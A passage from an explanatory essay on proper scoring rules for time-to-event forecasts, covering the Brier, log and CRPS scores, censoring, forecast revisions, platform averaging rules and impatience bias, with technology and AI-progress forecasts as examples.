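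Squaring the gap solves this problem. Stating 70% now gives an expected penalty of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21, stating 100% still gives 0.30, and no answer does better than 70%. This is the *Brier score*. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, trace it to a 1950 paper by Brier, the first to look for a rule that a dishonest forecaster could not play. In 1956 John McCarthy, better known for designing the programming language Lisp, stated the general condition. A scoring rule is *proper* if

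expected penalty for stating your true belief ≤ expected penalty for stating anything else

where both expectations use your true belief. It is *strictly proper* if only the true belief gives the lowest expected penalty.

### The log score and the CRPS

The Brier score grades the answer to one yes-or-no question, but a date distribution answers a whole series of them: will the event happen by 2020, by 2021, and so on? Two strictly proper rules are common for grading the whole distribution. The *logarithmic score*, or log score, is

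log score = −ln f(t)

where t is the actual date and f(t) is the probability per year that the forecast gave to it. The *continuous ranked probability score*, or CRPS, is

CRPS = ∫₀ᵗ F(s)² ds + ∫ₜ^∞ (1 − F(s))² ds

where F(s) is the stated probability that the event happens by time s. Until the event happens, the forecaster pays for having said that it would probably have happened already. For the time after it, the forecaster pays for having said that it would probably still not have happened. At each moment the amount added is the Brier score for the question "by now?". The CRPS is in years, and for someone who names a single date with certainty it is simply the error in years.

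Suppose a narrow forecaster spreads probability evenly over years 0 to 4, a wide forecaster spreads it evenly over years 0 to 20, and the event comes in year 10. Their CRPS penalties are

narrow: ∫₀⁴ (s/4)² ds + ∫₄¹⁰ 1 ds = 1.33 + 6 = 7.33

wide: ∫₀¹⁰ (s/20)² ds + ∫₁₀²⁰ (1 − s/20)² ds = 0.83 + 0.83 = 1.67

(the last figure differs from the sum because of rounding). Other dates would have given other results:

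| Event comes in | CRPS, narrow | CRPS, wide | Log score, narrow | Log score, wide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year 2 | 0.33 | 4.87 | 1.39 | 3.00 |
| Year 5 | 2.33 | 2.92 | infinite | 3.00 |
| Year 10 | 7.33 | 1.67 | infinite | 3.00 |

The two rules rank the forecasters differently for year 5. The log score gives the narrow forecaster an infinite penalty for assigning that date zero probability. The narrow forecast still scores better on the CRPS, because it was only a year out and the wide one had put most of its probability much later. The log score depends only on the probability assigned to the actual date, so the wide forecaster gets 3.00 in every row.

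A single event is weak evidence about who is the better forecaster. If the event was equally likely at any time in the 20 years, the wide forecast was perfect, and its CRPS would average 3.33, compared with 7.60 for the narrow forecast. But the event would still have a 27% chance of coming early enough to give the narrow forecast the better CRPS.

### Should being close count?

For many purposes, a score should penalize a near miss less than a distant one. A company that built a factory for year 4 would much rather wait until year 5 than until year 10, but the log score treats the two delays alike. Its penalties can also be so harsh that they discourage useful forecasts. Avati, Duan and colleagues (2018) found in *Countdown Regression* that computer models trained on the log score to predict when patients would die gave very wide ranges, sometimes too wide to be useful. The forecasting website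 Metaculus uses the log score but avoids infinite penalties by adding a little probability to every date, according to its *Scores FAQ*.

*Beyond Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* (Du, 2020) argues for the log score. Its main objection to the CRPS is that a forecast gets its best score when the event falls at the forecast's median, even if the forecast gave that date no probability. Suppose a forecaster says that a technology will arrive in years 0–2 if the government pays for it and in years 8–10 if companies have to, and considers the two cases equally likely. The CRPS is 2.08 if the technology arrives in year 1 or year 9, in the middle of a predicted period. If it arrives in year 5, which the forecaster had ruled out, the CRPS is 1.83, which is lower and therefore better.

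An arrival in year 5 improves the score, even though it means that neither of the two predicted routes worked as described. This is a serious drawback for anyone asking whether a forecaster's model was wrong. The log score for the same arrival would be infinite.

Du also shows that the CRPS can rank forecasts differently when time is measured on a scale that stretches some periods more than others. Switching from years to months makes no difference, but switching to ratios can. Suppose two people forecast year 4 and year 18 with certainty, and the event comes in year 10. In years, the errors are six and eight, so year 4 was closer. As ratios, year 4 was too early by a factor of 2.5 and year 18 too late by a factor of 1.8, so year 18 was closer. Someone who thinks of technological progress in percentages may well prefer ratios. For forecasts that spread their probability smoothly, the log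 score gives the same ranking on both scales.

Both rules are proper, so on average no forecast scores better under either than one that states the true probabilities. But real forecasters are all imperfect, and Waghmare and Ziegel point out that proper rules can rank imperfect forecasters differently even with unlimited data. *Predictive Inference Based on Markov Chain Monte Carlo Output* (2016) calls the choice between the two features "ultimately subjective". For a missed date, it is probably best to report both scores, since the CRPS measures how far off the forecast was and the log score shows whether the forecaster had allowed for what happened.

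### If the event has not happened yet

Anyone who grades a forecast before the event has happened knows only that its date is later than today. Statisticians call this *censoring*. The simplest way to deal with it is to pick one day and check whether the event had happened by then. Levermore (2023) did this for narrow tasks in a 2016 survey of AI experts. By his count, the experts' median predictions implied that nine milestones would have happened, and ten had. Their Brier score was 0.21. It would have been 0.26 if their predictions had all been later by a factor of 1.5, and 0.29 if they had all been sooner by the same factor. Either timing error would have made the forecasts worse than answering 50% to every question, which scores 0.25. However, this method ignores how late an event was if it happened before the chosen day.

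Taggart, Loveday and Louis (2026), in *Evaluating time-to-event forecasts under fixed-horizon right-censoring*, recommend adding up the Brier scores for every moment up to a fixed horizon τ and ignoring everything after it. This is a *threshold-weighted* CRPS:

CRPS up to τ = ∫₀^τ (F(s) − [1 if the event has happened by s, otherwise 0])² ds

If nothing has happened by year 10, the narrow forecaster's score so far is 7.33 and the wide forecaster's is 0.83. The narrow forecaster's penalty will grow by one for every further year of waiting. The wide forecaster's penalty will also grow, because half of that forecast's probability lies after year 10. If the event happens immediately, the wide forecaster's final score is 1.67, as before.

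A similar version of the log score is −ln f(t) if the event happens at time t, before the horizon τ, and −ln(1 − F(τ)) if it doesn't. In year 10 this score is infinite for the narrow forecaster and −ln 0.5, or 0.69, for the wide one.

Both versions are proper for the part of the forecast before the horizon. Some other methods are improper, though they look just as reasonable. For example, grading only the events that have already happened rewards forecasters for treating every event as certain to happen before the horizon. The average date errors in Mullins's review of old forecasts have this weakness.

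Another is the survival-CRPS, which Avati and colleagues proposed and called proper. It uses the whole CRPS if the event has happened, and only the part up to today if it hasn't. If the wide forecaster is scored by this rule with a horizon of ten years and the event comes in year 2, the penalty is 4.87. The forecaster can cut this to 4.03 by falsely claiming that all the probability after year 10 belongs just after year 10. If nothing happens by year 10, the penalty is 0.83 either way, so the false claim doesn't raise it. Later researchers proved that the rule is improper.

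### An experiment with five forecasters

Taggart and colleagues tested these rules on 10,000 simulated products, each of which fails after three stages that last three months, two months and one month on average. Five imaginary forecasters predict when each product will fail:

- Lucy knows only the overall pattern of failures.
- Muli also knows how long the first stage lasted.
- Hannah knows how long the first two stages lasted.
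- Penny knows as much as Hannah but thinks the last stage takes half as long as it does.
- Omar knows as much as Hannah but thinks the last stage takes three times as long.

Lucy, Muli and Hannah all use their information perfectly. A sound rule should therefore put Hannah first, and Muli ahead of Lucy.

| Rule | Lucy | Muli | Hannah | Penny | Omar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CRPS, all failures known | 1.374 | 0.949 | 0.495 | 0.576 | 1.001 |
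| Log score, all failures known | 2.275 | 1.858 | 0.992 | 1.290 | 1.429 |
| Linear score, all failures known (improper) | −0.122 | −0.186 | −0.502 | −0.670 | −0.251 |
| CRPS, only failures in the first 4 months (improper) | 1.749 | 0.841 | 0.315 | 0.237 | 1.127 |
| Survival-CRPS at 2 months (improper) | 0.059 | 0.025 | 0.007 | 0.005 | 0.025 |
| Threshold-weighted CRPS at 6 months | 0.627 | 0.440 | 0.232 | 0.275 | 0.380 |
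| Threshold-weighted CRPS at 12 months | 1.339 | 0.920 | 0.479 | 0.558 | 0.943 |

All three improper rules rank Penny first, although she always expects failure too soon. The linear score is −f(t), the log score without the logarithm, and it rewards her for being too sure. The other two favour her because they don't properly penalise her for products that are still working. The same rules would favour a technology forecaster whose dates are always too early.

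Even under a proper scoring rule, the ranking of two forecasters can depend on the horizon. Omar scores better than Muli at six months but worse at 12, because his extra information helps him in the early months and his mistake about the last stage hurts his score more later on. A reviewer who chose the horizon after seeing the results could decide which of them won, so both the horizon and the scoring rule need to be fixed in advance.

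The method also works on real forecasts of events that mostly don't happen. Taggart and colleagues at the Australian Bureau of Meteorology compared two systems that predict when a river will reach flood level. In more than 81% of cases, the river stayed below even the minor flood level throughout the seven-day forecast. The systems' average penalties at that level were 3.29 and 3.74 hours, a statistically significant difference.

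### Forecasts that give a median or a mean

Forecasters often publish one date instead of a distribution. If that date is a median, the penalty can be the error in years, with both the forecast and the actual date capped at the horizon. If the horizon is year 10 and the event hasn't happened by then, a median of year 8 has an error of two years so far, and a median of year 15 has no error yet.

Other quantiles need an uneven penalty. If a forecaster is 90% sure that an event will happen by a date, the penalty is 0.9 for each year the event comes after that date and 0.1 for each year it comes before. The small penalty for early events stops forecasters from naming a date so distant that the event is bound to come before it.

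No scoring rule applied before all the forecast dates have passed can always reward forecasters for stating their true mean date. Suppose two forecasters both give an 80% chance of arrival in year 5. The first puts the remaining 20% on year 15, for a mean of year 7, and the second puts it on year 20, for a mean of year 8. They give the same probability to everything that could be observed by year 10, so no score at that point can reward both of them for stating their true means. Taggart and colleagues prove that this holds in general. The median is year 5 for both forecasters, wherever they put the remaining 20%.

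### When observation stops at different times

Observation may also end at different times for different technologies, because a company closes or a government stops publishing the figures. *Proper Scoring Rules for Right-Censored Survival Data* (Jonkers, Van Wallendael and colleagues, 2026) extends the threshold-weighted scores to this case. If observation ended before the event, the end of observation serves as the horizon. If the reviewer saw the event, it may not be known when observation would otherwise have ended, so the score is an average over the possible horizons, weighted by their probabilities.

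For example, suppose the event comes in year 5, and the reviewer was equally likely to stop watching in year 10 or year 20. The wide forecaster's penalty is 2.08 with the 10-year horizon and 2.92 with the 20-year horizon, so the score is their average, 2.50.

The average is proper only if the end of observation is unrelated to the date of the event, given what the forecasters already knew. That is doubtful for many technologies, because a company is more likely to stop reporting on a project that is going badly, and then the projects with the latest dates are the ones that go unobserved. Jonkers and colleagues say that data on the observed projects generally can't show how much this distorts the scores. No score can grade the part of a forecast that lies beyond the longest observation, so two years of data can't test a five-year probability.

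The probabilities of the possible horizons must also come from a source other than the forecast. Yanagisawa (2023), in *Proper Scoring Rules for Survival Analysis*, suggested scores that fill in what probably happened after observation stopped. These scores are proper if the missing part is filled in from the true distribution of dates. Nobody knows that distribution, so people may be tempted to use the forecast itself instead.

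Jonkers and colleagues tested the substitute on 1,000 simulated cases under each of four patterns of censoring. Their own scores always ranked the true distribution first, but several scores that used the substitute did not. In a pattern designed to expose the weakness, three scores ranked the true distribution last of five, behind forecasts that put almost all their probability at the end of the period. Whenever observation stopped early, the substitute used those forecasts to fill in a very late date, and they then scored well for predicting it. A forecaster who counts an overdue technology as "merely late" makes the same mistake of using the forecast as evidence of what will happen next.

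### Scoring "never"

The ordinary CRPS can't usefully score a forecast that gives some probability to "never". In the 1,000-fold example, the forecaster gave "never" a 20% probability. If the technology arrives, that 20% adds 0.2², or 0.04, to the penalty for every later year, so the total is infinite however accurate the rest of the forecast was.

Taggart and colleagues therefore treat "never" as "not by the horizon". With a horizon of 20 years, the 20% counts as the probability that the event does not happen by year 20. If it doesn't, the log score is −ln 0.2, or 1.61. Metaculus similarly scores a date beyond the end of a question's range as if the question were yes-or-no.

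This makes the forecast gradable, but it also merges two very different claims. Suppose another forecaster agrees about the first 20 years but puts the last 20% on year 25 instead of "never". Both forecasters get the same score in year 20, even if the technology hasn't arrived and one now expects it in five years while the other expects it never to come. Telling them apart before year 25 would require scoring their forecasts of intermediate indicators, such as the year in which performance reaches 200-fold.

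### A wrong model can get the better score

Suppose performance in the 1,000-fold example grows 1.5x a year, so the technology arrives in year 17. One forecaster had the right model but expected performance to double every year, and spread the probability evenly over years 8 to 12. Another expected the technology to come from a government crash programme, which no government ever started, and spread the probability evenly over the next 40 years.

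| Forecast | CRPS | Log score |
|---|---|---|
| Steady growth, years 8–12 | 6.33 | infinite |
| Government programme, years 0–40 | 3.56 | 3.69 |
| Steady growth with an uncertain rate, years 8–20 | 1.75 | 2.48 |

The government forecaster wins under both rules even though everything in its model was wrong. The scoring is correct, because "some time in the next 40 years" was a better statement about the date than "years 8 to 12". The last row shows that the steady-growth model could have won easily if its forecaster had admitted to being unsure of the growth rate. The score penalized the forecaster's overconfidence about the date, but it can't show whether the underlying model was sound.

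A second score can help if the forecaster also publishes a date distribution for each of several growth rates. Suppose the steady-growth forecaster had predicted in advance that growth of 1.5x would mean arrival in years 15 to 19. That distribution would have a CRPS of only 0.33, so the wrong growth rate accounts for 6 of the original 6.33. The government forecaster's equivalent would be a distribution for the case in which a programme starts, but no programme started, so it could not be scored.

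Both scores are necessary, since a forecaster who always gets the growth rate wrong will keep giving bad dates however good the model is. Each score applies to a forecast as it stood on one day, so a forecaster who revises it every year will have a series of forecasts to score.

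## Can a score penalise moving the date without punishing honest revision?

A score can do this if the reviewer scores every forecast as it stood, including those the forecaster has since replaced, and adds no penalty for the change itself. A forecaster who repeatedly predicted too early a date for a technology is then penalised for each prediction. One who moved a date because of real news usually receives a smaller penalty than if they had kept the old date.

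### Grading only the latest forecast

Suppose a forecaster says in January 2011 that electric airliners will enter service that year. When none do, the forecaster moves the date to 2012, and keeps moving it back a year each January until the airliners arrive in 2021. A reviewer who grades only the final forecast gives a perfect mark to someone who was wrong ten times. Another forecaster who said 2020 all along gets a worse mark for being out by a year.

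Forecasting websites can overstate their accuracy in the same way. A comment on *Exploring Metaculus community predictions* pointed out that Metaculus's track-record page by default scored each forecast as it stood when the answer became known. This gave a better Brier score than the 0.126 the commenter found by scoring forecasts at all times.

Grading only the first forecast would prevent this, but then forecasters would have no reason to publish what they learned later.

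### A charge for every empty year

A better method is to ask each January for the hazard, the chance that the event happens that year, and to give each answer a log score. Suppose the event comes in year 11. One forecaster had said 50% every year and another 10%:

| | 50% each year | 10% each year |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty for each of the ten empty years | 0.69 | 0.11 |
| Penalty for year 11 | 0.69 | 2.30 |
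| Total | 7.62 | 3.36 |

On the latest forecast alone, the 50% forecaster wins by 0.69 to 2.30. The ten empty years reverse the result.

The yearly penalties add up to the score of a whole date distribution. If h₁ is the hazard stated for year 1, h₂ for year 2 and so on, the event can happen in year t only if it fails to happen in every earlier year, so the probability for year t is

f(t) = (1 − h₁)(1 − h₂) … (1 − hₜ₋₁) × hₜ

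Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

−ln f(t) = −ln(1 − h₁) − ln(1 − h₂) − … − ln(1 − hₜ₋₁) − ln hₜ

Each term on the right is one year's log penalty. The 10% forecaster in effect gave year 11 a probability of 3.5%, and the 50% forecaster gave it 0.05%, about 71 times less. We can compare the two forecasters before the event happens, because after ten years without it their running totals are already 1.05 and 6.93.

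The sum also works if the forecaster changes the hazards along the way. Suppose someone says 10% for five years, drops to 1% for the next five after a prototype fails, and goes up to 60% for year 11 because regulators have approved a plane. If the event happens in year 11, these revisions reduce the total penalty to 1.09, from 3.36 for staying at 10%. Taggart and colleagues state more generally that, under a strictly proper score, a forecaster who has extra information and makes the best use of it has a better expected score.

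Scoring only yearly hazards leaves a loophole, though. A forecaster can say every January that the event has a 1% chance of happening this year but a 90% chance within three years. After ten years without the event, the total log penalty is only 0.10, because the three-year forecasts haven't been scored. The remedy is to score them too. If the event comes in year 11, eight of the 11 three-year forecasts fail, and the log penalties for all 11 total 18.7. A forecaster who thought the chance was 10% a year would have given a three-year chance of 27% each time, for a total penalty of 6.4. However, the eight failures all come from the same late event, so they are much weaker evidence than eight independent failures would be.

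### Why a fine for changing one's mind backfires

It may seem simpler to charge forecasters directly for each revision. Suppose someone said 0.8 last year and now believes 0.2. The reviewer uses the Brier score and adds a fine equal to the square of the change. If the forecaster reports x, the expected penalty is

(x − 0.2)² + 0.16 + (x − 0.8)²

The 0.16 is the expected Brier penalty for an honest report, which no report can avoid. The other two terms pull equally hard towards 0.2 and 0.8, so the total is lowest halfway between them:

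| Report | Expected Brier score | Fine | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2, the true belief | 0.16 | 0.36 | 0.52 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0.34 |
| 0.8, no change | 0.52 | 0 | 0.52 |

An honest revision receives exactly the same total penalty as leaving the forecast unchanged. A smaller revision penalty still distorts the forecast, but by less. At a tenth of the size, the best-scoring report is about 0.25. If the full revision penalty applies every year and no more news arrives, a forecaster who minimises each year's total penalty will report 0.5, then 0.35, then 0.275. Readers would see a series of small revisions in the same direction, which Nordhaus treated as a sign of inefficient forecasting.

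Penalising revisions in only one direction doesn't help, because honest forecasts often drift one way while nothing happens, as Lewis (2023) argues in *Rational predictions often update predictably*. A penalty would also treat weak and strong evidence alike. Augenblick and colleagues found that people overreact to weak evidence and underreact to strong evidence, so a penalty that restrained the overreaction would make the underreaction worse.

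Augenblick and Rabin's test compares how far probabilities move with how much uncertainty falls. It is fairer because honest forecasters pass it on average. It can also pick out individuals, since forecasters who moved unusually far on one question tended to do so on others. But the test is an audit, and using it as a penalty brings the problem back. If the reviewer adds the excess movement from this one revision to the Brier score, the forecaster who went from 0.8 to 0.2 again does best to report 0.5. The test also can't detect a mistake in a revision that starts from 50%.

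Paying for improvement fails in the opposite way, by rewarding a deliberately bad first forecast. If forecasters are paid for the amount by which each new forecast beats their own previous one, their total payment is the first forecast's penalty minus the last one's. Someone who deliberately starts at 10% and then switches to 90% earns 2.20 under the log score if the event happens, without having learned anything. Prediction markets that pay for improving on the previous trader's forecast have a related weakness. *The Strategy of Experts for Repeated Predictions* (2017) describes proper scores as only "myopically" honest, which matters when an expert can trade again later and may gain by holding information back.

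### How forecasting platforms average scores

Most forecasting websites score a forecast for as long as it stands. On Metaculus, a forecaster might join a five-day question on day 2 with 40%, then move to 70% on day 3 and 80% on day 5. Their final score is the average of five daily scores. The score for day 1 is zero, and the score for day 4 uses the 70% from day 3.

If a forecaster's score is averaged over every year a question is open, earlier errors still count after a late change of mind. Suppose someone says for nine years that there is a 90% chance of electric airliners by 2020, then cuts this to 5% for the tenth. When none arrive, the average Brier score is 0.73. A colleague who said 50% throughout gets a better score, 0.25, even though the first forecaster's final 5% was much more accurate than 50%. The first forecaster cannot avoid the penalty by moving on to a new question about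 2030, because the old forecast stays in force until someone changes it.

This rewards people who join early and update often. Metaculus chose it because it wants to publish current forecasts, but acknowledges that people with good judgement can score badly because they forgot to update. It has considered ranking people on the forecast they held 10% of the way through a question's life. On a ten-year technology question, that would test what they believed after one year, when it was hardest to answer correctly.

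The average must cover the question's whole planned life, even if the event happens early. Sempere and Lawsen (2021), in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*, showed what happens otherwise. Good Judgment Open, another forecasting website, averaged Brier scores only up to the day the answer became known. Take a question with a 10% chance of a "yes" after two weeks, and otherwise a "no" after a year. If the event happens, the first two weeks are the forecaster's entire score. If it doesn't, they are only two weeks out of 52. The expected penalty for saying p in those weeks and zero afterwards is

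0.1 × (1 − p)² + 0.9 × (2/52) × p²

which is lowest at p = 0.74. Someone who believes 10% should say 74%. If the average always runs over the planned 52 weeks, both terms carry the factor 2/52 and the best answer is 10% again. Metaculus does this by entering zeros after an early "yes", which means that people who were right early sometimes get puzzlingly small scores. Good Judgment told Sempere and Lawsen that it already knew of the flaw, and that its private platform for superforecasters used a proper rule.

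Prizes can also give forecasters a reason to misreport their beliefs, even under a proper score. Sempere and Lawsen simulated a tournament with five questions and 30 other players. A forecaster who knew the true probabilities finished in the top three 13.5% of the time by reporting them, and 17.3% of the time by misstating the spread on two questions. A technology forecaster who wants to be famous for one startling success has a similar reason to exaggerate.

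### When an early event brings an early reward

Even with a correct average, impatience is still a problem. Forecasters who predict that a technology will arrive next year get their credit next year if it does, but those who doubt it will ever arrive may wait 20 years to hear that they were right. Sempere and Lawsen quote a highly ranked forecaster who wrote that a "no" would probably take five years, and "I wouldn't care about my Foretell predictions then".

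Hoga and Lehmann (2026), in *Time preference effects in forecasting*, worked out how such a person should misreport their probabilities to get the most from the score. Suppose a technology is equally likely to arrive in year 1 or year 11, and the forecaster cares half as much about a score received in year 11. The two probabilities then get weights of 1 and ½, so the forecaster does best to report 67% for year 1 and 33% for year 11.

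Their theorem says the same for any distribution of dates up to a fixed horizon. If F(t) is the true probability of arrival by time t, r is the rate at which the forecaster discounts the future, and the forecaster receives a CRPS penalty as soon as the event happens at time T, the best report is

G(t) = F(t) × E[e^(−rT) given T ≤ t] / E[e^(−rT)]

where E means the average over the true dates. Early dates have larger discount factors than late ones, so G(t) is never below F(t). For an event that is equally likely at any time in the next 20 years, the formula gives:

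| Discount rate | Reported chance by year 10 | Reported median |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | Year 10 |
| 5% a year | 62% | Year 7.6 |
| 10% a year | 73% | Year 5.7 |

An infinitely impatient forecaster would put all their probability on the earliest possible date. For questions that can only resolve early as "no", such as whether a particular team will win a knockout tournament, impatience instead pushes the forecast towards "no".

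Hoga and Lehmann tested whether people do this by comparing two kinds of yes-or-no question on Metaculus. In 775 questions, the answer was due on a scheduled date, as with an election. In another 798, the event could happen at any time before a deadline, so only "yes" could come early. When the 202 forecasters who had answered many of both kinds said 25%, the scheduled events happened 23.2% of the time and the unscheduled ones 17.1%.

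The gap remained after Hoga and Lehmann compared each forecaster's answers on scheduled events with the same person's answers on unscheduled ones and adjusted for topic. For events that happened 30% of the time, the typical forecast was 32.9% if they were scheduled and 36.4% if they weren't. For events that happened 70% of the time, the typical forecasts were about 70% and 79%. Removing the extra bias would have improved the Brier score on unscheduled events by at least 3.5%.

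Impatience is probably not the whole explanation. For impatience alone to raise a forecast from 70% to 79%, the forecaster would have to value points received early about 60% more than points received at the deadline, and the median forecast looked only 118 days ahead. People may also expect unscheduled events too soon. Hoga and Lehmann accept that their data can't fully separate this bias from impatience. They point to 197 questions on which only "no" could come early, where forecasts were too low on average, as they would be if forecasters were impatient. But the pattern there was less clear, and most of those questions were about sports and other competitions. In either case, forecasts of when a technology will arrive are likely to be too early, and long-range forecasts may be worse, since few long-range questions had been settled in time for the study.

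Hoga and Lehmann discuss four remedies:

- Pay more for later results, to cancel the discounting. At 5% a year, a reward after 20 years would have to be 2.7 times as large as one today. But the organiser would need to know each forecaster's discount rate.
- Ask whether the event will have happened by a fixed date, and withhold all scores until then. They think this is the best option in most fields. The date can't be so distant that nobody cares about the result, however, and several yes-or-no answers contain less detail than a full date distribution. Admirers on social media won't wait for the date either.
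- Offer no rewards. This removes a reason to be accurate as well as a reason to cheat, and reputation is a reward that organisers can't abolish. The Metaculus forecasters were mostly competing for reputation, not money.
- Correct the forecasts afterwards, which requires knowing how much each person distorts them.

Withholding scores until a fixed date also works with the yearly method. A reviewer can collect a hazard every January and publish the total only at the end of year 20, whether the event happened in year 2 or never happened.

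### Scoring the model and the date separately

Since a forecaster with a wrong model can win on dates, the reviewer also needs to score other predictions from the model.

Intermediate indicators are the easiest to collect. In the 1,000-fold example, a forecaster who expects steady growth might give a 90% chance that performance will grow by more than 40% in year 10, while one who expects a ceiling might give 10%. If performance grows by 50%, their log penalties are 0.11 and 2.30, and both can be calculated seven years before the technology arrives. The measurement is taken on a scheduled date whatever the result, so impatient forecasters gain nothing by distorting their forecasts.

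AI Digest ran a survey of one-year forecasts of AI progress, and Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* analyses the results. The AI Futures Project grades the intermediate predictions in AI 2027 separately from its date. But the project's headline figure, the pace of progress, compares single predicted values with what happened. It isn't a proper score, and it doesn't reward forecasters for stating their uncertainty.

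Forecasts conditional on inputs come closer to separating a rate error from a model error, and the log score divides neatly between the two. The probability of a particular input and a particular date together is the probability of the input multiplied by the probability of the date given that input. The penalties therefore add:

−ln P(input and date) = −ln P(input) − ln P(date given input)

Suppose battery storage grows by 4% a year and electric airliners arrive in 2028. Two forecasters had published probabilities for several growth rates and, for each rate, several arrival dates:

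| | Chance given to 4% growth | Chance given to 2028 at that growth | Input penalty | Model penalty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecaster A | 20% | 50% | 1.61 | 0.69 | 2.30 |
| Forecaster B | 60% | 5% | 0.51 | 3.00 | 3.51 |

Forecaster A misjudged the batteries but understood how airlines and planemakers would respond to them. B was right about the batteries and wrong about the response. The scores would therefore support a claim from A, but not from B, that only the timing was off.

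The method can grade only forecasts for inputs that occur. The 1976 fusion planners gave a date for most of their funding levels, but actual spending came closest to the level for which they gave none, so their forecast can't be scored. Forecasters may also control the inputs. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) notes that any ordinary scoring rule can be applied to conditional forecasts, but that most of the theory assumes forecasters can't influence what they predict. The head of a battery company can influence it by choosing how much to spend on research. The best trial so far is on old climate projections. Hausfather and colleagues compared warming with the forcing that actually occurred, but they did so decades later, and the modellers had not given probabilities for each level of forcing.

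A forecaster can also write down in advance how the date will change. In 2010 the airliner forecaster might have promised to re-estimate battery growth after five years and recalculate the date without changing the rest of the model. If growth turns out to be 4%, the rule gives 2028. If the forecaster announces 2022 instead and the planes arrive in 2028, the rule was right and departing from it caused a six-year error. If departures from the rule usually improve the forecast, the forecaster knows something that the written model leaves out.

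A fixed rule can still be wrong. Augenblick and Rabin tested an algorithm that updates the chance of winning during baseball games, and found that its probabilities moved slightly too little given how much uncertainty fell. But a fixed rule leaves a record that other people can check for such faults.

Few technology forecasters seem to have tried this. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) comes close. It grades a well-known essay that predicted AGI by 2027 and states in advance what evidence would reverse each verdict. But those conditions bind the grader, not the essay's author. The AI 2027 forecasters went further in November 2026, when they published the revised date from their August model alongside dates from simpler extrapolations. If a superhuman AI researcher arrives, anyone will be able to score the model's revision against the alternatives.
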